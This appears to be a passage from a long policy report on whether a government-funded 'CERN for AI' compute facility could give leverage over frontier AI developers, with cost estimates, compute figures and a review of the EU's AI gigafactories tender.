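# Whether a CERN for AI would give governments leverage over frontier AI developers

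## What a CERN for AI is, and what leverage would mean

A CERN for AI is a proposed public facility with a very large amount of computing power, which several governments would fund and govern together. The name comes from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states have funded jointly since the 1950s. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and politicians have used the name for plans that share little beyond pooled funding. Some are meant to help European industry, and others to gain influence over the frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. These are mainly OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX).

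Frontier developers need enormous computing power, so governments that controlled enough of it could attach conditions to its use. Developers that dislike the conditions may be able to get computing power elsewhere, so governments' influence would depend on how much computing power these companies use, who owns it, and what they would lose by refusing the conditions.

### What compute is and how to count it

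Compute is the computing capacity used to develop and run AI models. Most of it is in data centers full of AI accelerators, chips specialised for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Developers use compute for training, the long calculation that produces a model; for experiments, the many smaller runs that help researchers decide what to train and how; and for inference, the running of finished models for users. These uses compete for the same budget and often for the same chips, so a popular product can leave less compute for research.

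Final training runs use a smaller share of a developer's compute than the attention they get in policy debates might suggest. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's chips and data centers, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A public facility that hosted only big training runs would therefore handle a minority of a developer's computing.

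Chips differ a lot in speed, so a raw count of them is nearly useless. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's theoretical peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, counts as about 0.66 of an H100, and each GPU in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems counts as 2.53. The unit doesn't account for memory, networking and software, which determine how much of that peak speed a real workload gets.

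Companies often describe their data centers in gigawatts of electrical power. In January 2026 the world's AI chips, then about 15 million H100-equivalents, needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The compute a gigawatt can support depends on the chips. With its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, so a gigawatt runs about 690,000 of them. A GB200 chip draws about 2,090 watts and does 2.53 times the work of an H100, so a gigawatt supports about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Some owners also include cooling and other overhead in the figure they announce, which can add 10% to 70%. Two sites with the same announced power can therefore differ by a factor of two in compute.

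### Three kinds of proposal

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" loosely enough to cause confusion. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, cites a catalogue by the Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, which found 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects using the phrase in different senses. Miles Brundage supports the idea in *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a "CERN for AI"*, but he lists choices that the phrase leaves open, including the project's goals, its members, what companies would get for joining, and whether it would replace private developers or operate alongside them. Most versions propose a laboratory that would catch up with frontier developers, a single facility for all frontier training, or a public utility.

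The European version of a CERN for AI is a catch-up laboratory. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for a second term as President of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". The proposal came in a passage on weak European productivity and did not mention restraining anyone. In *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*, Reddel and Pataki (2024) argued for pooling because the best AI chips cost too much for any single European company or country. They estimated that a world-class developer would cost €30–35 billion over three years, and they expect a commercial and political position in return. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, they describe an institute that would build and sell trustworthy models, pay dividends to its members, and face less competitive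 pressure than private laboratories.

This version has come closest to being put into practice, though only as a grant to one consortium, which is much less than a treaty laboratory. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), a call for proposals from February, offers EU funding for one project to train a European frontier model. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*, by June the Commission had picked the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, which plans an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters (adjustable values). Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* extends the catch-up idea beyond Europe, to mid-sized economies that would combine their compute to avoid depending on American or Chinese models.

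The single facility is a much more radical plan. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, outlined it in a Future of Life Institute project summary, *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024). One international facility would run all frontier training, a separate agency would monitor compliance, and only countries that committed to safe practices could import AI chips in large numbers. A year earlier, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis had gone further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), proposing one highly secure institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI and a global moratorium on everyone else. Member states would order cloud companies to block any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what went into OpenAI's GPT-4. The proposal relies on compute being physical, since inspectors can find a data center far more easily than an algorithm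 that fits on a memory stick. The paper concedes that better algorithms would weaken this control and that the threshold would have to fall over time. It does not address the major question of whether a moratorium is politically feasible.

Belfield later narrowed the plan. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) argues that a joint project including China is "neither feasible nor desirable", because frontier AI has military uses and spies would target the facility. Belfield therefore thinks CERN is a poor model and prefers the F-35 fighter programme, which is led by the United States, with allies and companies sharing the cost. Belfield ranks such a project against a purely private one and a purely national one on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, and last on feasibility. These rankings are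 one author's contribution to a debate. Brundage proposes a related plan, in which a growing coalition of companies and countries would secure its chips and data centers first and pool its work on capabilities later. Brundage hopes the coalition would by then be so far ahead that a rival cutting corners on safety could not catch it.

The public utility would own chips and let others use them. LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes open datasets for AI, launched the petition *Securing Our Digital Future* (openPetition, 2023) for an international facility where researchers would train open-source models on 100,000 accelerators, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents if it used the best chips of that year. Christoph Schuhmann, one of LAION's founders, told Sifted that a board of professors, open-source researchers and mid-sized businesses should decide who gets access. Von der Leyen's own use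 of the comparison also moved toward a public utility. In February 2025, the Commission President announced four "CERN-like" computing centers that would be open to all companies, The Decoder reported.

LAION proposed a utility to free small laboratories from dependence on large ones, and none of the utility proposals was designed mainly for OpenAI or Google. Even so, the utility is the version in which a public owner would most directly set terms for a developer.

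### Landlord, competitor, monopolist

Each kind of proposal implies its own route to influence, and the routes fail for different reasons.

A CERN for AI could rent compute to developers and write conditions into the lease, such as government testing before a release, security standards for the model's files, or a share of capacity reserved for public research. The conditions would bind only the companies that choose to sign.

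A competitor trains its own models instead of hosting other developers. It gains influence if people use its models, or if having them lets governments turn down foreign ones. This works only if the models are good enough, and the record of developers that fell behind is discouraging. Leicht's *The Moonshot* argues that middle powers should try to build frontier models anyway, but points out that xAI, with some of the largest data centers in the world, ended up renting compute to Anthropic.

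A legal monopolist gets its leverage by forbidding the alternatives. Under the MAGIC plan, developers would have to use the public facility or be absorbed into it, because training anywhere else would be a crime. The control would come from the ban and the chip controls that support it, while the public data center would only house the permitted work. A government able to enforce such a ban could impose most of the same conditions without owning any chips. Belfield's ideas for domestic regulation would do this by letting companies accumulate chips only if they submit to oversight.

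European governments may also have a tool like this already. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year…*, describes a strategy from a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager. The group wants willing states to exploit Europe's position in the chip supply chain, above all the lithography machines that makers of advanced chips need from the Dutch company ASML. This pressure works by threatening everybody's chip supply and requires no public data center.

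### Leverage as an inequality

Leverage here means the power to change what a developer does because losing the compute would cost it more than complying. For a landlord one can write this down exactly. A developer accepts the terms if

$$C < V_{\text{public}} - V_{\text{outside}}$$

$C$ is the burden the terms place on the developer through staff time, delayed products and disclosed secrets. $V_{\text{public}}$ is what the public offer would be worth to the developer after rent, with no terms attached. $V_{\text{outside}}$ is what its outside option, the best supply it could get elsewhere, would be worth to it, also after rent. The right-hand side is the difference between these two values, and it limits how demanding the landlord's terms can be.

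Suppose a developer wants 100,000 H100-equivalents for a year and expects the work it does on them to be worth $3 billion. A commercial cloud charges $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, close to the $1.95 that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024. Over the year's 8,760 hours, that comes to about $1.75 billion, which leaves the developer $1.25 billion. The public facility charges $1.60 an hour, or $1.4 billion for the year, which leaves $1.6 billion. The developer is therefore $350 million better off at the public facility, before any conditions. It would accept pre-release testing that costs it $100 million. If the facility instead required it to hold back its main product for three months, at a cost of $1 billion, it would use the commercial cloud.

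Now suppose that every commercial provider has sold out for the year. The developer's outside option is then worth nothing, the gap becomes the full $1.6 billion, and the developer will accept even the three-month delay. The public facility has the same chips at the same price as before, so all of the extra leverage comes from the shortage at commercial providers.

Size also affects leverage through the gap. With ten times the chips at the same discount, and proportionately more valuable work to do on them, the gap in the first example grows to $3.5 billion and covers the cost of the delay. Scale helps because the benefits of a site grow with its size, while some terms, such as a delay to the developer's main product, cost the developer the same however few chips it rents. The operator of a small site can realistically set rules for the work done on its own machines, but it needs to matter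 to the developer's entire business before it can set rules for that business. In this example, though, taxpayers also pay for the leverage, because the gap consists entirely of the discount.

The tenant's bargaining position weakens once it has moved in. Its software is tuned to the site, its users depend on it, and finding a replacement might take many months, so its outside option is now whatever it could get at short notice. A landlord could use that moment to demand more. The developer can foresee this and will want a long contract with fixed conditions before it signs. Eviction would also hurt the landlord, which in the example would lose $1.4 billion a year in rent. If the tenant was the anchor customer, the buyer whose early commitment made the site financeable, it knows that eviction could cause the facility to fail.

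### Who has the compute now

The strength of a developer's outside option depends a good deal on whether it owns its data centers. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the five largest developers' total compute for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Whose data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
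| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Mostly the parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly the parent company's, some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

OpenAI's figure is one of the more reliable ones because the company disclosed its capacity (1.9 gigawatts), and its reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion implies nearly the same capacity. Anthropic's is less reliable because it comes from a memo to investors by OpenAI, its direct rival. In the memo, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of its own, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offers several explanations, such as late growth and cheaper chips, without settling on one. The figures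 for Google and Meta are uncertain because outsiders can't see how each parent company divides its chips between its AI laboratory and everything else.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Together they account for about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, a little under half of the five developers' total, which makes them the obvious customers for a public landlord. The other three are integrated developers, meaning that their corporate groups own most of the data centers they use. Google alone owned about five million H100-equivalents, a quarter of all the AI compute in the world, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A public landlord has little to offer a company that can reassign chips from its own cloud business. Integrated developers do rent some compute: Meta signed large cloud contracts from late 2025, and Google has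 begun renting from SpaceX. But a company that rents to supplement its own hardware can refuse a lease much more easily than one that rents nearly all of its compute.

Much of the world's compute was also outside these five companies. The median estimates of their compute add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's main estimate of the world's working total at the time is 16 million. If new chips take longer to install than Epoch AI assumes, the total falls to about 12 million and the five companies' share rises to half. Others were using the rest for advertising systems, smaller models and much else, but a rich developer can outbid them.

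That cushion may be shrinking. By May 2026, prices per GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year, and Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. It gave the example of two companies that together hold a fifth of the world's compute. If they quadrupled their fleets every year while the world total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. Long before that, a provider with spare compute would have customers with few alternatives. The same growth would quickly make a facility of fixed size small by comparison. One that matched OpenAI's whole fleet in December 2025 would be a quarter of the fleet's size a year later if OpenAI kept growing at its earlier pace.

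Stanciuc estimates that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI data center capacity. That would have been about 800,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, fewer than Anthropic alone was using. Aghion and Vestager back a strategy to raise Europe's share to 15% by 2030.

Belfield expected cost to push companies towards governments, because building a cluster for hundreds of billions of dollars would mean "betting the company". So far, companies have been willing to take that risk. Epoch AI expected their capital expenditure on AI, which covers buildings, power equipment and chips, to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. European physicists pooled their money for accelerators that nobody else was going to build, whereas a public AI facility would enter a market with many private providers of computing power, several of them richer than its sponsors.

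The inequality also gives a way to examine real facilities, public or private, in which one party supplies compute to a frontier developer:

1. How large was the site beside its tenant's whole fleet? A site that supplies 5% of a developer's compute gives its owner little hold over the company as a whole.
2. Who paid for it? An owner that needs the tenant's rent to service its debts will think twice about eviction.
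3. Who came? If only companies with no other supplier sign up, the owner has leverage over them and none over the developers it wanted to influence.
4. What terms did the owner set? Price and delivery dates are ordinary business. Conditions on how the tenant trains, tests or releases its models are the ones that bear on governance.
5. Did the terms hold once the tenant found another supplier, or wanted one?

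## The 2024 blueprint and what such a facility would cost now

The most detailed budget for a CERN for AI comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. Its 2024 paper *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, estimates the cost of each item a European facility would have to buy, for a total of €31.5 billion over three years. The €30–35 billion that Reddel and Pataki give in their articles is based on this budget, which they both worked on. Other proposals from that period ranged from €25 billion to €110 billion.

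The laboratory would have about 3,000 staff. Juijn and colleagues don't think Europe should try to beat American companies at their current methods, because those companies have years of confidential know-how and will keep better infrastructure. They want three to ten research programmes to look for trustworthy AI in directions that companies neglect. Each programme would still need a lot of compute, since nearly every approach to AI improves with scale and good researchers go where they can get chips. Juijn and colleagues rejected renting compute from foreign cloud companies because Europe would then depend on those suppliers.

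The hardware list starts with 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, which Juijn and colleagues wanted in place by 2026. Each superchip combines two AI accelerators with an ordinary processor, so the facility would have 400,000 accelerators. At 2.53 H100-equivalents each, that is about 1.01 million H100-equivalents. Juijn and colleagues would put the chips on at most five campuses, because chips that train one model together exchange data constantly and long distances slow them down. They thought a campus with a fifth of the chips, about 200,000 H100-equivalents, could still train a model like those that leading companies were developing in 2024.

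### The budget, line by line

The blueprint gives its assumptions in a footnote, so the arithmetic is easy to check. The "recomputed" column below applies those assumptions as written, and the last column changes only the power supply assumption. Amounts are in billions of euros over three years, and some totals differ slightly from the sum of the lines because of rounding.

| Item | Assumption | Published | Recomputed | With 824 MW |
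|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 superchips at €65,000 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Interconnect | 28% plus 15% of the chip cost | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Buildings, cooling, power equipment | €14 million per MW for 470 MW | 6.5 | 6.6 | 11.5 |
| **Capital expenditure** | | **24.5** | **25.2** | **30.1** |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Energy | €0.07 per kWh, 80% utilisation, 25% overhead | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
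| Other operations | Lump sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | | **31.5** | **31.5** | **37.1** |

Two of the blueprint's cost figures do not follow from its own assumptions. One is for interconnect, the switches and cabling that let chips exchange data. The blueprint adds 28% to the price of the chips for connections within a rack and 15% for connections between racks. On €13 billion of chips, that comes to €5.6 billion, or €6.1 billion if the second markup applies on top of the first, but the blueprint lists €5 billion.

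The budget's energy figure is further off. Computing equipment rated at 470 MW and running at 80% of capacity, with another 25% for cooling and other overhead, uses about 12.4 terawatt-hours in three years. At €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, that costs €0.86 billion, but the budget allows €1.5 billion. The two discrepancies almost cancel, so the total still comes out at €31.5 billion.

The blueprint's staff cost estimate can be reproduced, but it may be too low. Average pay of €500,000 a year is generous for a public institute, but according to the blueprint, Google DeepMind has offered top researchers millions of dollars in equity. Doubling everyone's pay would add €4.5 billion.

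A bigger problem is that 470 MW is far less than the chips in the budget need. It works out to 1,175 watts per accelerator, while a GB200 needs about 2,090. Good evidence from a real site supports the higher figure. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceX disclosed in a securities filing that the first 110,000 of these accelerators at Colossus 2, its site in Memphis, account for about 210 MW. At that rate, 400,000 would draw about 760 MW, before any allowance for computing equipment outside the servers.

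OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, nearly matches the facility that Juijn and colleagues proposed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists it in November 2026 at 824 MW and 1.019 million H100-equivalents, or about 403,000 of the blueprint's accelerators. At 824 MW, the European facility's buildings, cooling and power equipment would cost €11.5 billion, and its total cost would rise by 18% to about €37 billion.

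At 824 MW, the energy cost also comes to €1.5 billion, which matches the blueprint's figure. The blueprint may have used a realistic power figure for the electricity bill and a much lower one for the buildings, although its footnote gives only the 470 MW figure.

### What a gigawatt costs

The low power figure is also why the blueprint looks so expensive per gigawatt. Dividing €24.5 billion by 470 MW gives €52 billion per gigawatt, or about $60 billion at $1.15 per euro, the rate used throughout this section. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power (the power supplied to computing equipment), with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility connections.

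At 824 MW, the blueprint's capital expenditure is about $42 billion per gigawatt, and most of the difference from Epoch AI's estimate disappears. Chips and interconnect cost $21.4 billion by either method. The remaining difference is in the buildings, for which Juijn and colleagues allow €14 million (about $16 million) per megawatt and Epoch AI allows $12 million.

Published costs per gigawatt vary widely, partly because they measure power differently. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the price at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which leaves out some of the networking and other computing equipment. Adding Epoch AI's usual 14% to the power to cover that equipment lowers the figure to $38.6 billion per gigawatt, practically the current estimate, so the higher figure doesn't show that costs have since fallen. Per gigawatt of total power, including cooling,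 the cost is about $30 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein thought Nvidia was anticipating later, more expensive generations of chips.

Epoch AI's $38 billion estimate comes from a model that applies one price per watt to every site, so it isn't evidence of what any particular site cost. It can be checked against recent borrowing for Anthropic's data centers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion loan for more than a gigawatt of Google TPU systems, and $15.2 billion of loans for buildings with 1.43 GW of IT power, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Together, these loans come to at most about $45 billion of debt per gigawatt. The actual cost per gigawatt is lower if the TPU systems total well over a gigawatt,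 and higher if the developers put a lot of their own money into the buildings. A public buyer could reasonably plan with $38 billion, but the bill could easily be a fifth higher.

### Running costs and replacement chips

Electricity is a small part of the yearly cost of a running data center. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site belonging to a large American cloud company costs $8.5 billion a year to own and operate. Its model converts the price of the servers and buildings into equal yearly payments that include the cost of capital. Each year's payment is 24% of the purchase price for servers and networks, and 13% for buildings. Applied to the $26 billion and $12 billion above, these rates give $7.8 billion. The remaining $0.7 billion or so covers everything else, including about $0.6 billion for electricity.

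The largest uncertainty is how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI's estimated yearly cost rises to about $13 billion per gigawatt if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

The blueprint's budget covers only three years, so it leaves out the cost of replacing the chips. If they last four years, the facility would then need another €18.6 billion for new chips and interconnect, or about €4.6 billion per year of operation. That is roughly twice the combined yearly cost of staff, energy and other operations. A government that agreed to the published budget would be committing itself to a second purchase almost as large as the first, soon after the funded period ended.

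### How long a record lasts

Epoch AI also tracks the largest single AI data center. In September 2024 it was SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, reached 300,000 in June 2025. Meta's Prometheus reached 760,000 in May 2026, and Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July. The record has grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Late in 2026 Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2 at 1.475 million, close to that trend.

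Juijn and colleagues allowed for this growth. They planned for 1.01 million H100-equivalents, about ten times the capacity of the largest site in late 2024, and no single site reached that size until the middle of 2026. If Europe had built the facility on time, its total compute would have matched that of the world's largest site, though each of its five campuses would have had a fifth of the total. If the same facility opened now, it would have about 70% of Colossus 2's capacity.

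If the record grows 3.3-fold a year, a site that matches it on opening day has about 30% of it a year later and about 9% after two years. The growth rate is estimated from ten data points with considerable measurement error. When Epoch AI varied the data to allow for that error, most of the growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, so the share left after one year could be from 20% to 43%.

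Companies' building plans suggest a figure near the top of that range for the coming year. In June 2026 Epoch AI did not expect any site to be much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. It projected that Meta's Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. A public site with Colossus 2's current capacity would have about 40% of Hyperion's projected capacity. But some of these plans may shrink. In October 2026 Epoch AI cut its projection for a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.25 million.

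Among the sites in the 2025 version of Epoch AI's database, construction took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt of total power. Getting electricity can take longer. Quartz (2026) reports an average wait of 128 weeks for large power transformers, and five to ten years to plan, permit and switch on new transmission lines, compared with 18 to 36 months for a data center. Governments would also have to agree on the money and the location first. If two years pass between choosing the facility's size and opening it, and the record keeps growing at its historical pace, the designers need to aim for eleven times the current record just to match it on opening day. In 2024 Juijn and colleagues aimed for ten times, which was about right.

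Replacing the chips doesn't solve the problem either. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site doubles only every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. Better chips supply the rest of the 3.3-fold annual growth in compute, which suggests that they add about 40% more compute per watt each year. If that pace continued, an owner that kept its buildings and power supply and replaced the chips after four years would get about four times the compute. Over the same four years, the power record would have grown 28-fold. Extrapolating that far is risky, and the companies' plans for 2028 already fall short of it, but a site with a fixed power supply clearly falls behind even with the newest chips.

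A site equal to Colossus 2 needs 1.25 GW of IT power. To still match the record a year later, it would need about 2.9 GW if the historical trend continued. The extra 1.6 GW would cost $61 billion, more than the original site.

### Three sizes at current prices

A facility's cost depends on which rival it has to match. The table gives costs for a site as large as the biggest private one, a fleet as large as OpenAI's, and a tenth of the world's AI compute. It assumes that new chips would provide as much compute per watt as those at Colossus 2, about 1.18 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Building costs $38 billion per gigawatt, and owning and running the site costs $8.5 billion per gigawatt a year. The yearly figure already includes a share of the building cost, so adding the two columns together would count that cost twice.

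| Size | H100-equivalents | IT power | Cost to build | Yearly cost to own and run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest private site, late 2026 | 1.48 million | 1.25 GW | $47 billion | $11 billion |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.5 GW | $56 billion | $13 billion |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2026 (projected) | 5.2–7.0 million | 4.4–5.9 GW | $170–220 billion | $38–50 billion |
| A tenth of world compute, late 2026 | 3.7–5.3 million | 3.2–4.5 GW | $120–170 billion | $27–38 billion |

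OpenAI has two rows because the only firm estimate of its fleet is a year old. Epoch AI expects the company to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If the fleet grew in line with spending, it would reach 5.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. If it quadrupled again, as it did in 2024 and 2025, it would reach 7 million. Owning a fleet of that size would cost $38–50 billion a year, which is roughly consistent with the expected spending. But that spending covers a year in which the fleet is growing, and it includes the profits of the companies that own the data centers, so the lower end is more likely.

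The world total is also uncertain. If the 16 million H100-equivalents working at the end of 2025 grew by a factor of about 3.3 in a year, the average rate since 2022 in Epoch AI's chip production series, there would be about 53 million at the end of 2026. A second estimate starts from the 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracks, which have 15.7 GW of IT power. At the compute per watt of the five largest, that is about 17 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI believes its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, so the total would be about 37 million. This second estimate may well be too high, because smaller and older sites have less efficient chips. It could also be far off in either direction, since the 90% range for the coverage runs from 30% to 79%.

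A public site as large as the biggest private one would therefore have only 3% or 4% of the world's compute. It would have between a fifth and a third as much as OpenAI probably uses, and this comparison matters more if governments are renting compute to developers. To provide most of a single large developer's compute, governments would have to spend well over $100 billion, and more every year to keep up.

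All of these sums depend on the assumed chip life. With a five-year life, a site of Colossus 2's size would need one new set of servers within a decade, costing about $32 billion. Adding the original $47 billion and about $9 billion for electricity, maintenance and staff would bring the decade's total to about $88 billion. With a four-year life, the site would need two new sets, and the total would be about $120 billion. Later servers would provide far more compute for the same money, but other developers' servers would improve too.

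### Rent as income

In the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint, Juijn and colleagues treat renting out the chips as a fallback. If the research fails, they argue, the owner can recover most of the infrastructure spending by renting the clusters to companies and academics who are short of compute. Rental prices rose in the first months of 2026, which made this a better fallback than a sceptic might have expected in 2024. Renting would still have recovered less each year as newer chips came into service and the old ones wore out.

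The sequel, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), published in early 2025, keeps the €30–35 billion estimate. It proposes an institution under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU set up joint undertakings for research. The founding members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, with partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Most of the money would come from the EU, member countries and selected companies, supplemented by industry funding for particular programmes, licensing fees and compute rental.

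Petropoulos and colleagues list renting out chips as a source of income, alongside licences. The oversight they propose covers the institution's own work. A board of member countries would guard its mission, and two boards of independent experts would check its research and the release of its models. A company that rented chips would be an ordinary customer. The institution would also have little leverage to impose safety conditions if it could offer only capacity left over from its own research, because a developer can't plan a major training run around chips that the institution might need back.

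The 2025 paper also argues that money has become less decisive, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had recently built a strong model with relatively few resources. If this is right, a laboratory could catch up more easily, but a facility that rents compute to developers would have less leverage, since developers who need less compute have less reason to accept its terms.

The leverage a public owner could gain from low rent depends on how far below the commercial price it could go. A site the size of Colossus 2 would have to charge about $0.82 per H100-equivalent per hour to cover its costs if tenants used it fully all year, or $1.25 if its chips lasted only three years. Commercial cloud companies charge more than their costs, and a public owner could give up that profit.

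It could also borrow more cheaply than private builders. For the loans that funded Anthropic's TPU systems, investors asked for 5.75% on the largest part of the debt, most of which the chip company Broadcom had promised to cover if Anthropic stopped paying. They asked for 8.5% on a smaller part that had no such promise and would be repaid last. If a group of European governments could borrow at 3% instead of 5.75%, they would save about $1.3 billion in the first year on a $47 billion site, or 12% of what the site costs to own and run. In return, the governments would take on the risk that investors charge for.

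A discount of $1.3 billion would easily cover the cost of pre-release testing, but probably not of a long delay. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. At that rate of growth, keeping a new model off the market for three months could plausibly cost a company several times a year's discount. Governments that wanted such a delay would need to offer a much larger subsidy or hope for a shortage.

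### Compared with other budgets

These sums are ordinary for the companies. A record-sized site costs $47 billion, a little less than OpenAI's compute spending for 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and may spend $600–700 billion in 2026, according to Quartz. About four weeks of their 2026 spending would pay for such a site. Arnold (2026), an analyst at BloombergNEF, estimates that capital expenditure by the 14 largest listed data center operators will be close to $750 billion for the year, up from a little under $450 billion. These totals include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud servers, so they overstate the spending on AI, but not by enough to change the comparison.

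The EU's annual budget is a little under €200 billion, most of which goes to farming, poorer regions and other long-standing programmes. A site of Colossus 2's size would cost about €41 billion, which is a fifth of one year's budget, or about 7% of each year's budget if spread over three years. The corrected blueprint, at €37 billion over three years, would take about 6%. A tenth of the world's compute would cost €105–147 billion, and a fleet like OpenAI's at the end of 2026 would cost €146–195 billion. National governments could contribute much more than the EU itself, and the Centre for Future Generations expects them to, but they would have to keep contributing at a similar rate for as long as they wanted to keep up.

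Developers can readily raise such sums themselves. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, it had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue. By August 2026 investors had lent nearly $50 billion for the buildout, secured mainly by Anthropic's promise to pay for the compute and by its suppliers' guarantees. Broadcom and its financial partners call the TPU loan the first transaction in a platform that should support more than 20 GW for frontier developers by 2028. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 20 GW would cost about $760 billion.

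This makes public money a weak attraction as long as lenders remain willing, which may not last. In June 2026, the capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, so the largest builders were coming to depend on outside finance too. If that finance became scarce, some developers would find a public facility much more attractive, and its owners could ask for more in return. The owners would need to have built it, or at least secured its power supply, before the shortage began.

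## The EU's AI gigafactories

The EU has taken the idea of a CERN for AI as far as a tender with a budget, rules and deadlines. Companies would build as many as seven large data centers, which the EU calls AI gigafactories, and public bodies would buy computing time in them. The EU would be an anchor customer and own none of the buildings or chips, which explains most of what the programme can and can't do to a frontier developer.

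### From a comparison to a contract

In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion plan for four "CERN-like" computing centers. In her State of the Union speech that September, she called the private sector's response "overwhelming", according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), an essay from Open Future, a think tank that works on public digital infrastructure.

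The job went to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers. This first required a change to that body's rules, and in January 2026 Council Regulation 2026/150 added gigafactories to its mission. The regulation allowed the EU either to pay part of the cost of the computing equipment up front or to promise to buy computing time of equivalent value. In both cases the EU's share may not exceed 17% of the equipment cost, and participating countries have to put in at least as much.

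Before the tender, EuroHPC JU said in a set of answers for governments that each consortium would choose between the two. The final tender offers only the purchase of computing time. Public payments begin when a site opens and run for five years, so the consortia have to raise the whole cost of construction themselves, though they can show lenders the EU's promise. This is harder on the consortia but safer for the EU, which pays nothing for a site that never opens and can withhold payments if an operator breaks its contract.

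National governments have little say in who wins. They had to commit money before the call opened, they are supposed to avoid discussing bids with particular consortia, and they take no part in the evaluation. They have to keep this distance, at least until the award, because EU law restricts the aid a government may give to companies, and a payment counts as national aid more easily if the government picked the recipient. EuroHPC JU warned that even a government that reserved its money for single-country projects might be steering the choice too much.

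The AI gigafactories call, planned for February 2026 or later, opened on 30 July. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) announced up to seven gigafactories in at least seven member states, with winners due in early 2027 and operations due to start within 18 months of selection.

### What governments pay for

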